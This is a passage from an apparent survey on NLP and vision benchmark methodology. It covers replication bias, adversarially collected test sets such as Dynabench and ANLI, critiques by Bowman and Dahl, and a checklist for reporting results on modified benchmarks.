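Matching the original images was harder than it seemed because, with only about ten workers per image, some unclear images get a high selection rate by luck. If the pool contains many unclear images, a sample chosen by measured rate will be harder than its measured rates indicate. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) measured the rates again and corrected for this bias. After the correction, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

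*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) reports a similar experiment with new SQuAD test sets. It found no evidence of adaptive overfitting. Models scored lower on the new sets, and the size of the drop depended strongly on where the passages came from. People's scores were much more stable.

The ImageNet models lost nearly 12 points even though nobody had tried to remove a cue. A drop of a few points on a rewritten test is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut without a check on whether the new test is harder.

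### Whether changed data make a good benchmark

A test can reveal a shortcut and still be a poor measure of overall ability. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) set four conditions for a benchmark: high scores should imply real skill at the task, labels should be reliable, the test should be able to detect meaningful differences between models, and it should not reward harmful social biases. They argue that collecting items that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" to meet these conditions.

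A test built from the questions a filter model fails leaves out whatever that model already does well, even if the task requires it. Another model can also score higher on the test just because it fails different questions, without being better overall. Suppose two models each fail 20 of 100 questions, with no overlap. On a test made up of the first model's 20 failures, the first scores 0% and the second 100%.

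*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) points out that even a careful person sometimes disagrees with the majority label, so researchers could build a test from only those items and that person would score 0%. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on tests collected this way are meaningless as measures of ability.

Bowman and Dahl would rather improve ordinary test sets, which come from the same source as the training data, but this is expensive. As models improve, the differences between them shrink, and reliably detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as detecting a rise from 80% to 81%. By their optimistic estimate, 500,000 NLI items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

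*Dynabench* (2021) defends such tests. It introduced a platform where people write items to fool a current model, and it accepts that these items may be unnatural or depend too much on the chosen model. To address this, it proposes using several different models and testing on every earlier round of items as well as on good ordinary test sets, just as programmers keep old software tests when they add new ones. Adversarial items cost about $1 each, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for SNLI and MultiNLI, but the paper argues that they could be worth the extra money if the benchmarks last longer.

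Researchers disagree about how much the choice of model matters. *Dynabench* notes that results on ANLI, an NLI dataset of examples people wrote to fool a model, don't differ dramatically between models. Phang and colleagues found that most models scored around chance on ANLI's second and third rounds, but that RoBERTa-large, the model people had tried to fool, scored markedly below chance. They caution that ANLI and a similar reading test involve too few target models for firm conclusions.

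The two sides disagree less about finding shortcuts than about what the main benchmark should be. HANS doesn't need to cover all of inference to show that BERT relied on word overlap. Bowman and Dahl suggest contrast sets to fill gaps in ordinary tests, though they warn that experts tend to write about phenomena that researchers already study. Their strongest objections apply to tests made from one model's failures, especially when people treat the score as a measure of general ability.

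### What a report should contain

A report should give the date and version of each model, because these results go out of date quickly. In Bowman's comparison, Jia and Liang's distractors lowered the F1 of the best model in the original 2017 study from 81 to 39, and lowered the F1 of XLNet, a 2019 model, from 89 to 69. Researchers still kept citing the 2017 results as evidence about current systems.

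Dhar and colleagues list other details that evaluation reports often omit, including scoring choices and failures on individual items. For a changed benchmark, a useful report would include:

- the skill being tested, the suspected cue, and the score that the cue alone would produce on each version
- how people or programs selected and edited the items, and which models influenced the choice
- scores for the same trained model on both versions, split by right answer and by whether the cue is right, with a margin of error for the difference
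- human scores on the same items, with the number of people, their instructions and pay, and how often they agreed on the label
- how the researchers chose the model's settings, and whether they used the changed test to do so
- the result of training on a few changed items, if possible, with scores on both versions
- the prompts, scoring rules and individual answers, so that others can check the errors
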